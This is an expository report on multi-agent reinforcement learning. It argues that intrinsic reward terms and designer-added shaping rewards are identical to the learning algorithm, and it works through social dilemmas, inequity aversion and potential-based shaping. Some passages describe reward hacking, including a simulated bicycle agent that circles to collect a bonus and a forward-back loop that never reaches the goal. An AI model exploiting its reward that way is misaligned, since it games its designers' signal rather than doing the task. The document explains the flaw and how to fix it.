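# Intrinsic reward terms and reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why they are mathematically equivalent and why the interpretation still matters

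## What does it mean to add a term to an agent's reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, such as one for collecting an apple and zero for stepping across empty ground. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in the same environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

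Researchers often add a term to an agent's reward, such as a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar places or a small penalty for earning more than its neighbours. Some describe the added term as intrinsic motivation, a drive that belongs to the agent, such as curiosity or a sense of fairness, while others describe it as reward shaping, a designer's way of steering the agent towards useful behaviour. The two descriptions come from different parts of psychology, but both can apply to the same line of code.

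### States, policies and returns

The usual model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the agent and all the apples on a grid. The agent picks an action, the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives the number the agent receives. Both functions depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" means.

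A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it sets the probability of each action. Learning consists of changing the policy so that the expected return goes up. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value. When γ is 0.9, it counts for less than a thirty-thousandth, so the agent has practically no reason to prepare for it.

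A Markov game extends the model to several agents that share one state and act at the same time. The next state depends on all their actions. Each agent has its own reward function, which may also depend on everyone's actions. The game is purely cooperative if all the reward functions are identical, and purely competitive if the rewards always sum to zero. Most of what follows concerns games between these extremes. Each agent usually sees only part of the state, and the environment keeps changing from its point of view because the other agents are learning too.

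With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others, so there is no longer a single best policy. Game theorists instead use the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable in that sense, but it can still be bad for every agent.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its longer relatives

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with one state and one move. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, a survey of research on cooperation, use these payoffs:

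| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns you one point more whatever the other player does. So the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had cooperated. Players are tempted to defect both by greed, because exploiting a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, and by fear, because being the lone cooperator earns 0 instead of 1. Other dilemmas have only one of these temptations. Players defect out of greed in Chicken and out of fear in the Stag Hunt.

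Real dilemmas seldom consist of one simultaneous move. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out that people cooperate or defect over time, by degrees, and with only partial knowledge of what others are doing. Cooperation is then a property of a whole policy, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with a set of cooperating policies and a separate set of defecting ones. To test a game, the researcher plays the policies against each other, averages the long-run payoffs and enters them in a two-by-two table like the one above. The game is a sequential social dilemma if mutual cooperation yields a higher average payoff than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting and being exploited, and if either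 greed or fear is present.

Deciding which policies count as cooperative is awkward. In Gathering, one of the games that Leibo and colleagues built, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. The researchers measured how often a policy fired the beam and treated frequent firing as defection. This measure is sensible, but they had to choose both the measure and the threshold for defection. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are both near the prey when one of them catches it. Both games produced the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet the same change to one factor could encourage cooperation in one game and discourage it in the other, so a two-by-two table evidently leaves out a good deal about how agents learn.

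### Cleanup and Harvest

Two later games have become standard test beds for added reward terms. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues ran both in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), with five agents on a grid, each seeing a 15-by-15 window around itself. An apple gives a reward of 1. Every agent also has a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss subtracts nothing. There are no other extrinsic rewards.

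Cleanup is what economists would call a public goods problem. Apples grow in a field some distance from a river. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples appear more slowly as the waste builds up, and stop appearing when it reaches 40 per cent. Each episode begins just past that point, so no agent gets any reward until one of them cleans the river. Cleaning itself earns no reward, and an agent at the river is away from the field, where the others are eating the apples its work has produced.

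Harvest is a commons problem in which an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 0.05 with three or more neighbours, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. A spot with three neighbours therefore recovers in about 20 steps on average and a spot with one neighbour in about 200, while a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples in each patch, but an agent that leaves an apple risks losing it to another agent.

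Hughes and colleagues extended the definition of a sequential social dilemma to more than two players to cover Harvest and Cleanup. They compared the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changed. To get agents that reliably cooperated or defected, they altered the environment. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and in Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean. The resulting curves confirmed that both games are dilemmas. Both are also intertemporal, meaning that defecting is always the best policy over a short enough horizon and the harm comes later. Ordinary learning agents trained only on their own rewards failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game.

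### The composite reward

That failure is one reason for adding a term. The other common reason is that rewards in many tasks are so rare that an agent wandering at random hardly ever comes across one. In both situations the designer keeps the original reward and adds a second quantity with a weight w:

r_total = r_extrinsic + w · r_added

The added quantity can be positive or negative, and w sets how much it counts. Mu and colleagues put a weight on each part of the sum, while *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, uses a single coefficient between 0 and 1 to balance the two parts. These forms are equivalent as long as the extrinsic reward has positive weight, because multiplying an agent's entire reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best for it.

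In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a term can change which action is best. Suppose the added quantity is the other player's payoff and w is one half. Two cooperators then receive 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 each, a lone defector receives 4 + 0 = 4, a lone cooperator receives 0 + 2 = 2, and two defectors receive 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 each. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does (4.5 against 4, and 2 against 1.5), and the same holds for any w above one third. The payoffs in the original game are unchanged, and a lone cooperator still gets 0 there, but the players learn from the modified rewards, which no longer pose a dilemma.

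An agent learns from the composite reward, while designers generally want to know how well it does on the original one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes shaping as training the agent on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the added term, and evaluating it on R alone.

### What authors call the second part

Authors mostly agree on the sum and disagree about the name of its second half.

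Du and colleagues use "reward shaping" for anything an agent receives on top of its game reward. They reserve "intrinsic motivation" for additions made only from other agents' extrinsic rewards, because these represent social motives beyond the agent's own selfish reward. The half-share of the other player's payoff in the example above fits this definition, but a curiosity bonus does not, even though curiosity is the textbook case of intrinsic motivation in the single-agent literature. In the same paragraph, they also describe shaping in general as giving the agent an "intrinsic reward", so they use "intrinsic" in both a broad and a narrow sense.

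Mu and colleagues use one weighted sum for all the reward terms and classify the terms by source. Motivation is intrinsic when an agent cares about others' reward as well as its own, and external when it comes directly from other agents. A penalty for out-earning one's neighbours is thus intrinsic, and a gift of reward from a neighbour is external. They also count as intrinsic a bonus for social influence, which an agent earns when its actions change what other agents do. It is hard to see how this bonus meets their definition, since it does not depend on how much the others earn. Du and colleagues, whose survey was published within about a year of Mu and colleagues' survey, instead group gifting with the inequality penalty under "other-regarding preferences".

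*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses the neutral word "pseudo-reward" for any term a designer adds to an agent's reward, and distinguishes intrinsic motivation from shaping in two ways. By custom, researchers tend to call a term intrinsic motivation when it would make sense in almost any environment, such as a bonus for novelty, and shaping when it draws on knowledge of a particular task, such as a bonus for keeping a football-playing robot close to the ball. Formally, a shaping function may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, while an intrinsic motivation function may depend on the agent's entire history. A novelty bonus needs that history because novelty depends on what the agent has seen before.

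These two tests can disagree. A bonus for the first visit to a particular room in a particular maze is specific to that task, but it still depends on history. The result of the formal test also depends on what the designer counts as part of the state. Hughes and colleagues penalised differences in the agents' recent earnings, not just in their rewards at a single step, so the penalty depends on the past. But they also let every agent observe the running totals of those earnings. If those totals are part of the state, the current step is enough to compute the penalty, so under the formal test it counts as shaping rather than intrinsic motivation, even though its values are unchanged.

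*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives a rival definition, under which a reward is intrinsic if it is computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. A bonus that a simulator computes from the distance to a goal the agent cannot see would not be intrinsic. A penalty on inequality would be intrinsic if the agent can observe the other agents' rewards, but not otherwise. This is probably the easiest of the definitions to apply unambiguously. It also has the least to do with motives in the ordinary sense, because a designer could write an entirely task-specific reward that uses only what the agent observes.

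"Shaping" has no settled meaning either. Bahrpeyma restricts it to rewards that designers add to the task reward, whereas *ARMS* (2026), which presents an automatic shaping method for several agents, also counts replacing the task reward. Bahrpeyma includes exploration bonuses among shaping methods, but acknowledges that this follows from the definition and that the inventors of those bonuses may not have thought of them as shaping. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both terms, calling the added term an "intrinsic reward" and the sum that contains it a "shaped reward".

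### Two words from psychology

Some of this confusion comes from shaping's origins in the study of operant conditioning, which B. F. Skinner set out in 1938. A trainer who wants a pigeon to peck a disc first rewards it for turning towards the disc, then only for approaching it, and finally only for pecking it. Bahrpeyma traces a line from this work through the training of physical robots in the 1990s to the modern formula R + F. This kind of training depends on someone outside the animal who uses rewards to achieve a goal, which the pigeon need not share or know about.

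The idea of intrinsic motivation comes from psychology. In the 1950s psychologists were trying to explain why animals explore and handle objects when there is no food to gain. The later standard account, by Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, contrasts doing something because it is satisfying in itself with doing it for a separate outcome. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Andrew Barto and colleagues with bringing the idea into the reward function in 2004. The survey compares extrinsic rewards to goals that supervisors or employers set.

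The psychological distinction does not carry over neatly to games like Cleanup. People who are intrinsically motivated to clean a river find the cleaning satisfying in itself. An agent penalized for unequal earnings gets nothing from the cleaning as such. It learns to clean because more apples for the others mean a smaller penalty, which looks very much like a separable outcome. Researchers use "intrinsic" here for the agent's stake in how the earnings are spread. That is closer to what economists mean by a preference, and Hughes and colleagues took their penalty from an economic model of fairness. They use the vocabulary of both intrinsic motivation and shaping for this one mechanism, apparently without finding this strange. They describe the model's terms as "intrinsic payoffs", but they also write that the penalties have the effect of operant conditioning, citing Skinner, and call punishment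 in Harvest "a valuable shaping reward for learning".

Because usage is loose, the rest of this report uses the following definitions. Extrinsic reward is the reward an agent receives from the game or task itself. An intrinsic term is a quantity that a designer adds to the extrinsic reward and describes as the agent's own motivation. The composite reward is the sum of the two, and the agent learns from this sum. A social preference is a term that makes an agent's reward depend on how other agents are doing. One example is inequity aversion, which penalises earning less or more than others. Reward shaping has its broad sense of any reward that a designer adds to guide learning, so every intrinsic term is also reward shaping. Potential-based shaping, always called by its full name here, is the special mathematical form that leaves the solutions of a problem unchanged.

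In this usage, "intrinsic" is a designer's description of a term, which may or may not be right. An added term can be interpreted as a drive that belongs to the agent (the internal reading) or as an incentive that a designer, an institution or another agent supplies (the external reading).

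## Why does the learner treat an intrinsic term and a shaping reward as the same thing?

A learning algorithm receives the composite reward as a single number. The designer may think of part of that number as the agent's sense of fairness, or as a fine, but the code that updates the policy uses neither interpretation. Two designers who add the same number at the same moments therefore get the same agent. A short proof of the equivalence is still useful because it identifies the conditions on which the equivalence depends, and several well-known agents don't meet them.

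### The equivalence and its proof

Let mₜ stand for everything a learner carries from one step to the next, such as the parameters of its policy, its estimates of future reward and its stored experience. At step t the learner receives an observation oₜ and draws an action aₜ from its policy. It then receives the composite reward rₜ + xₜ, where rₜ is the extrinsic reward and xₜ is the added quantity, already multiplied by its weight. An update rule U produces the learner's next condition:

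mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ, rₜ + xₜ, oₜ₊₁, ξₜ)

The last item, ξₜ, stands for any random numbers the algorithm uses, for instance to choose which stored experiences to learn from again. The name of the reward term is not an input to U.

Suppose a designer runs the training twice, calling xₜ "inequity aversion" in the first run and "reward shaping" in the second. Both runs use the same algorithm, settings, starting condition m₀, rule for computing xₜ and random numbers, including those that drive the environment. The two learners start out identical and receive the same observation, so they take the same first action. The environment then moves to the same next state and returns the same reward r₀. The rule for the added term gives the same x₀, so U, given identical inputs, produces the same m₁. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the two runs remain identical.

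In practice the random numbers differ from run to run, but each possible draw leads to the same result under both names. Every sequence of actions, every update and every final policy therefore has the same probability under both. With several agents, mₜ holds the condition of all the learners, and the proof does not change.

The result holds whether or not learning converges, the term is small, or the term helps. It shows only that calling the term an intrinsic reward or a shaping reward makes no difference to learning. Adding the term normally changes what an agent learns, and only a term with a special mathematical form is guaranteed not to.

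Researchers often take the equivalence for granted. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that designers can add "auxiliary intrinsic rewards" to the game reward, a method known in the literature as reward shaping. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, counts intrinsic rewards in general as reward shaping, though they need not be potential-based and so may change the optimal policy. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) calls a bonus for agents that act on people's behalf an "intrinsic reward term" in the theory and reward shaping in the implementation.

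### Two updates with numbers

Q-learning is one of the standard algorithms. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + k[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

Here k is the step size, r is the reward, and the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state s'. Suppose an agent in Cleanup eats an apple. Its current estimate for eating is 2, the best estimate in the next state is 3, γ is 0.9 and k is 0.1. The apple gives a reward of 1, and the designer adds −0.4 because the agent is ahead of its neighbours. The composite reward is 0.6, so the bracket is 0.6 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.3 and the new estimate is 2.13. Without the added term, the bracket would be 1.7 and the new estimate 2.17. The added term therefore lowers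 the estimate by k times 0.4, or 0.04, whether the designer meant it to represent guilt or a tax.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of estimates and adjust the policy itself. In the basic version, which Yuan sets out, each action the agent has taken leads to the update

θ ← θ + k γᵗ G ∇ln π(a|s)

where θ is a parameter of the policy π, and G is the discounted return from that step onwards. The last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. Take a policy with a single parameter that cleans with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise eats. At θ = 0 both actions have probability 0.5, and the last factor for cleaning is 0.5. Say the agent cleans at the first step, a neighbour eats an apple at the second, and the agent eats one at the third. Its extrinsic rewards are 0, 0 and 1. A term worth half the neighbour's reward adds 0.5 at the second step. With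 γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.26, and with k = 0.1 the first action moves θ to 0.063. The probability of cleaning rises from 0.5 to about 0.516. Without the term the return would be 0.81 and the probability about 0.510. Again only the sum enters the calculation.

### Where the learning agent ends

An obvious objection is that intrinsic rewards and shaping rewards come from different sources. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) takes the common view that an intrinsic reward comes from the agent itself and not from the environment. In that paper, the intrinsic reward is the payoff an agent imagines it would get by playing against itself. A designer's fine seems to come from outside the agent.

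The objection confuses two meanings of "agent". Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a warning from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook against identifying the reinforcement learning agent with a whole animal or robot. Researchers usually draw the reward as the output of a "critic" in the agent's environment. But Singh and colleagues point out that "the critic is in an animal's head", where the processes that produce reward signals monitor the animal's own body as well as the outside world. They therefore divide the environment into an external environment, which is the world beyond the animal's body, and an internal environment, which contains the critic and everything else inside the body except the part that learns from reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that even the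 learner's "actions" need not be movements and could include the release of a hormone.

In this picture, curiosity and the pleasure of food or praise both start inside the animal but outside the learner, and they reach the learner only after the critic has turned them into a signal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* that the line between internal and external environments cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward. One of their examples is the monkeys that Harry Harlow studied in 1950, which worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any food reward. This is a model case of intrinsic motivation, yet the monkeys' interest depended on the puzzles, which were external. Similarly, hunger is an internal state that affects how rewarding food is, even though food is a model case of extrinsic reward. Singh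 and colleagues still distinguish the two kinds of reward by degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success, but reinforcement learning algorithms do not use this distinction.

The same argument applies to machines. A robot playing Cleanup might carry a chip that counts everyone's apples and computes the penalty for being ahead. If an engineer moves the chip to a distant server and sends the penalty by radio, the policy receives the same numbers and learns the same behaviour. Whoever controls the server gains some power over the robot, which may matter a great deal for other reasons, but U does not change. A robot also has no skull to mark where its body ends, and Barto admits that even for animals he relies on a common-sense notion of an organism's boundary.

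### What the equivalence requires

The proof rests on a few conditions, and each of them can fail in a real system:

- The numbers must match step by step. A penalty of 10 at the end of an episode and a penalty of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps have the same undiscounted total, but they produce different updates.
- Both designers must add the number to the extrinsic reward, before the algorithm does anything else with it.
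- The algorithm must use only the sum. If some part of it handles the two components separately, it matters which component a number belongs to.
- The term must have no other route to the agent's behaviour. If one agent can observe the size of its penalty and the other cannot, they have different inputs.

Real drives often break the last condition. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Rats that had trained while hungry but were well fed for the test ran more slowly at once, before they could find the food less rewarding. Hunger had affected their behaviour directly, and the equivalence covers only the effects of a drive that work through reward. An artificial agent could also have such a drive if its policy observed its level of hunger.

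### Terms that depend on the past

The proof does not restrict how the designer computes xₜ, so it holds for terms that depend on the whole past. But such terms do not fit the form of a shaping function F(s, a, s'), which depends on only one transition. Lidayan and colleagues point out that extrinsic reward plus a history-dependent term is in general not a valid reward function for a Markov decision process. The theories of shaping and optimal policies both assume a valid reward function.

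Running totals of reward are the standard example in social dilemmas. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, gave each agent j in Cleanup and Harvest a total that fades over time:

eⱼ(t) = η eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t), with η = 0.975

An apple counts for about half its value after 27 steps. The comparison uses a fading total because agents rarely earn rewards at the same time, so their rewards at a single step would be a poor measure of who is better off.

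Suppose there are two agents and the penalty for being ahead is 0.05 times the gap between their totals. The totals are 4 and 1 when the leading agent eats an apple. Its total becomes 0.975 × 4 + 1 = 4.9 and the other's becomes 0.975, so the gap is 3.925 and the penalty is about 0.196. If both totals start at zero instead, eating the apple makes the gap 1 and the penalty 0.05. The positions, the action and the next positions are identical in the two cases, so no function F(s, a, s') of these inputs can give both penalties.

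As with Hughes and colleagues' penalty, the remedy is to make the totals part of the state. Let the new state be z = (s, e), where e lists the totals of all the agents. The next totals follow from the present ones and the rewards of the current step, so the chance of moving from one enlarged state to another is

P(s', e' | s, e, a) = P(s' | s, a) if e' = ηe + r(s, a, s'), and 0 otherwise

where a now stands for the actions of all the agents together. The enlarged process is again a Markov game, because z and a contain everything needed to predict z'. And the penalty depends only on e', so it has the form F(z, a, z'). A term that looked back over a thousand steps has become ordinary reward shaping at the price of one extra number per agent. Nobody has to show those numbers to the agent for this to work. An agent that does not see them sees only part of the state, as agents in these games do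 anyway, but it cannot tell whether its next apple will cost 0.05 or 0.196.

Many methods that seem to change during training apply a fixed rule to a changing input. Bahrpeyma classes these as static shaping over an enlarged state and separates them from methods whose rule someone revises during training. His examples of static shaping include potentials that depend on the agent's current belief about a hidden situation or on the step it has reached in a plan. The penalty on running totals is also static shaping as long as its weights stay fixed.

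Some social terms depend on models that are still learning, and for these, including the totals in the state is not enough. In a second version of their agents, Wang and colleagues replaced the totals with each agent's running prediction of its future extrinsic reward. The neural networks that make these predictions improve with training, so the same situation can yield different values of the term at different points in training. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to judge how the others are doing, and those judgements also change as the model improves. Such a term is a function of one transition only if the state also contains the networks' parameters.

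### Shaping over what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues enlarge the state to include the agent's entire history. They use the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which models an agent that does not know which decision process it is in. The agent starts with a prior probability for each process it might be in and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Each state is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the physical state and h is the history of all states, actions and rewards so far. An entire learning algorithm then counts as one policy, because it maps the history to the next action.

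In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or crawl to a neighbouring bush for a penalty of 5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten there is better food nearby. A caterpillar that crawls over, finds nothing and comes back is in the same physical state as before, but it is in a new state in the Bayes-adaptive model because it now knows that the bush is empty. It therefore has no reason to go again.

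In this model, any quantity computable from the history is a function of the state. A novelty bonus for the first visit to the bush is therefore a valid shaping function over pairs ⟨s, h⟩. So is the furthest distance the agent has reached, which Lidayan and colleagues use in Mountain Car. In that task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and its record distance can be computed from its history but not from its current position and velocity. On this basis, Lidayan and colleagues treat all added rewards as shaping and can extend the guarantees of potential-based shaping to potentials over histories.

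The framework also explains why curiosity bonuses and goal bonuses feel different, even though both can be seen as one kind of reward. Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a Bayes-adaptive state into two parts. The value of information is the extra return the agent can expect because of what it has learned. The value of opportunity is what its physical state would be worth if it had learned nothing. Novelty bonuses signal the value of information, and a bonus for being near the goal signals the value of opportunity.

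Social preferences fit this scheme less well. A penalty for out-earning one's neighbours is usually meant to make the agent take less than it could, not to correct its estimate of how much it can earn. Lidayan and colleagues use "reward hacking" for an agent that ends up maximising the composite reward at the expense of the real one. By that definition, an agent that cleans the river while others eat is reward hacking, even though the penalty's designer wanted that behaviour. The paper's model also has only one learner. A natural extension would treat the other agents as part of the unknown environment, but the history would then contain only what the agent has seen of them.

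If the state is the agent's full history, no state occurs twice in a single lifetime, so requiring a reward to depend only on the present state rules out nothing the agent could work out from its own experience. The intrinsic term and the shaping reward again have the same form, largely because "state" now means everything the agent has been through. This definition is legitimate and supports real theorems, but for a penalty on running totals, adding only those totals to the state is more informative because it identifies exactly which numbers from the past matter.

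### In the reward or in the update

Many current algorithms have two parts, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return to expect from each situation. This critic is part of the learner, unlike the one in an animal's head. After each action, the algorithm calculates the advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic expected, and uses it as the coefficient of the policy update, where the example above used G. Mohamed and colleagues point out that a social term can be added to either the reward or this coefficient. Adding it to the reward changes what the critic learns and, through the critic, the advantage, whereas adding it to the coefficient changes only the direction of the policy update.

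The two placements differ because of a property of policy gradients. Suppose the designer adds to the coefficient a quantity b that is the same whatever action the agent takes. Averaged over the policy's actions, its contribution to the update is

Σ π(a|s) · b · ∇ln π(a|s) = b Σ ∇π(a|s) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions always sum to 1, so the changes in them sum to zero. A quantity like b can therefore make the updates more or less noisy, but it doesn't change the average update.

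A penalty for being ahead is often of this kind. Suppose an agent can grab an apple now or wait, and if it grabs, it will be ahead at the next step and receive −0.4 there regardless of its next action. If the penalty is added to the reward, with γ = 0.9, it lowers the return from grabbing by 0.36, and the agent learns to grab less. If the penalty is added to the coefficient instead, it enters only at the next step, where it applies equally to every action and cancels. The coefficient for grabbing never includes it, so the agent keeps grabbing. In a single-step game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is no later penalty, so the two placements give the same update on average.

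When an agent is ahead of another, Mohamed and colleagues' rule shifts weight in the coefficient from the agent's own advantage to an estimate of how well things went for the other, rather than simply adding inequity aversion to the coefficient. The agent's return still includes no penalty for being ahead, and in their experiments inequity aversion worked only in the reward. A purely benevolent term can still work in the coefficient, because how well things go for the others may well depend on what the agent has just done.

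Bahrpeyma classifies methods that change the gradient but not the reward separately from reward shaping, and the guarantees for shaping do not automatically apply to them. Renaming a term in the gradient's coefficient does not change the learner, but moving a term from the reward to the coefficient does, even if its formula and name stay the same.

### When the two parts stay separate

Other algorithms receive both parts of the composite reward but do not simply add them. Singh, Barto and Chentanez built an agent for a simulated playroom with a light switch and other objects. The agent receives an intrinsic reward when a light or sound changes unexpectedly, in proportion to how badly it had predicted the event. It also learns reusable skills, such as turning on the light. The values that guide its overall behaviour come from the sum of the two rewards, while the values inside each skill come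 only from extrinsic reward and a fixed value for completing the skill. This presumably preserves the skill of turning on the light after the light stops being surprising. Relabelling one unit of intrinsic reward as extrinsic would therefore change the updates to the skills but not the update to the overall behaviour.

*An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration* takes the separation further. The agent learns one set of values for the task from external reward alone. A second set determines how it behaves while exploring. The agent learns this set without external reward, from an intrinsic reward that depends on how the first set is changing, so there is no composite reward.

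Wang and colleagues come closer to the simple case because their policy learns from the sum of the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. But their network predicts the two rewards separately and takes the most recent value of each as an input. In the version that compares the agents' predictions of extrinsic reward, moving an amount from one reward to the other would change those predictions, and so change the social term computed from them. The sum could therefore stay the same at one step but change at later steps.

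For a fixed policy and a common discount factor, the expected return from the composite reward is the sum of the expected extrinsic and intrinsic returns, so exact predictions of the two parts add up to the prediction for the whole. The totals can differ when the two predictions assume different future actions. Suppose the next state offers two actions, one worth 3 in extrinsic return and 0 in intrinsic return, and the other the reverse. Q-learning on the composite reward values that state at 3. Two separate Q-learners would each assume the action that is best for their own reward, so their values would add up to 6, although the agent can take only one of the two actions. Different discount factors also make the totals differ. With γ = 0.99 for extrinsic reward and 0.9 for intrinsic reward, a reward of 1 that is 20 steps away counts for about 0.82 if it is extrinsic and 0.12 if it is intrinsic.

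Some systems contain one learner inside another, so "the learner" is ambiguous, and it matters which one receives the added reward. In one experiment by Lidayan and colleagues, an outer algorithm trains an agent to play two slot machines for ten pulls, with payout probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The agent sees only the real payouts, and only the outer algorithm receives the added reward. In Wang and colleagues' system, each agent instead learns from the composite reward, while an outer process of simulated evolution selects among the agents and their intrinsic terms using only extrinsic reward.

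### Terms that use information the agent lacks

Designers can often see the whole simulation, so they can compute a term from facts that the agent never observes. The proof still holds, because two learners that receive the same numbers make the same updates. But such a term is not a function of the agent's own history, so the agent could not have computed it, and the Bayes-adaptive model cannot treat it as shaping over the agent's knowledge. Mohamed and colleagues raise this objection to most social preferences, which depend on other agents' rewards. Those rewards are available in simulations, but agents elsewhere would seldom see them.

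An intrinsic term and a shaping reward can differ in value as well as in interpretation. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, payoffs depend on a multiplication factor that each agent observes with some uncertainty. An agent's actual payoff uses the true factor, while its imagined payoff uses the observed one. If a designer who knew the true factor used it in the formula for imagined payoffs, the resulting reward would differ from the agent's own whenever the agent had observed the factor wrongly.

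Inequity aversion is especially sensitive to this because the penalty is not proportional to the other agent's earnings. Suppose an agent's running total is 4 and the other's, which it cannot see, is equally likely to be 0 or 8. The penalty for being ahead is again 0.05 times the gap. A designer who sees both totals will apply a penalty of 0.2 half the time and none the other half, which averages 0.1. An agent that estimates the other's total at its mean, 4, will conclude that they are level and apply no penalty. Mohamed and colleagues warn of this mismatch in their own method, whose reward models predict averages. An agent could instead average the penalty over both possibilities and apply 0.1 every time, which would match the designer's penalty on average but not at any single step.

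One way to close the gap is to build the term only from what the agent can see. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* does this with a bonus that depends on public signals and on whether the agent itself has cooperated. If the term depends on something the agent can't see, the reward can convey information as well as an incentive. In the hidden-totals example, a charge of 0.2 reveals that the other agent has earned nothing. An agent that takes its recent rewards as an input, as Wang and colleagues' agents do, can then act on that information.

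## When does an added reward leave the game's solutions unchanged, and what happens when it does not?

Adding a term to the reward usually changes which policies are best, sometimes in ways the designer did not intend. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to circle its starting point, collecting the bonus on part of every lap.

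Klassen (2016) illustrates the fault in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, using a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move forwards, moving forwards gives 2 and moving back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forwards and back again. If later rewards count in full, it does best by repeating this forever and never reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every move back fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

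Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. Roughly speaking, the agent earns a bonus for reaching a state with a higher potential and pays it back on leaving. Ng and colleagues proved that a term of this form leaves the optimal policies of a Markov decision process unchanged, however badly the designer chooses the potential.

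### Why the added terms cancel

Consider an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its shaping rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The second bracket subtracts the γΦ(s₁) that the first added, the third subtracts the γ²Φ(s₂) that the second added, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the infinite sum is −Φ(s₀).

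The agent has not yet acted when it is in s₀, so no policy can affect Φ(s₀). Every policy's return falls by this same amount, which preserves the ranking of the policies and the gaps between them. A policy whose return is within 0.01 of the best under the shaped reward is therefore equally close to the best under the original reward.

Individual shaping rewards can still be large and positive. If states A and B have potentials 2 and 5 and γ is 0.9, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and moving back earns 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2. The discounted total for the loop is 2.5 − 0.9 × 3.2 = −0.38. An agent that stays in A for the same two steps earns −0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.38, so the loop earns no more shaping reward than staying.

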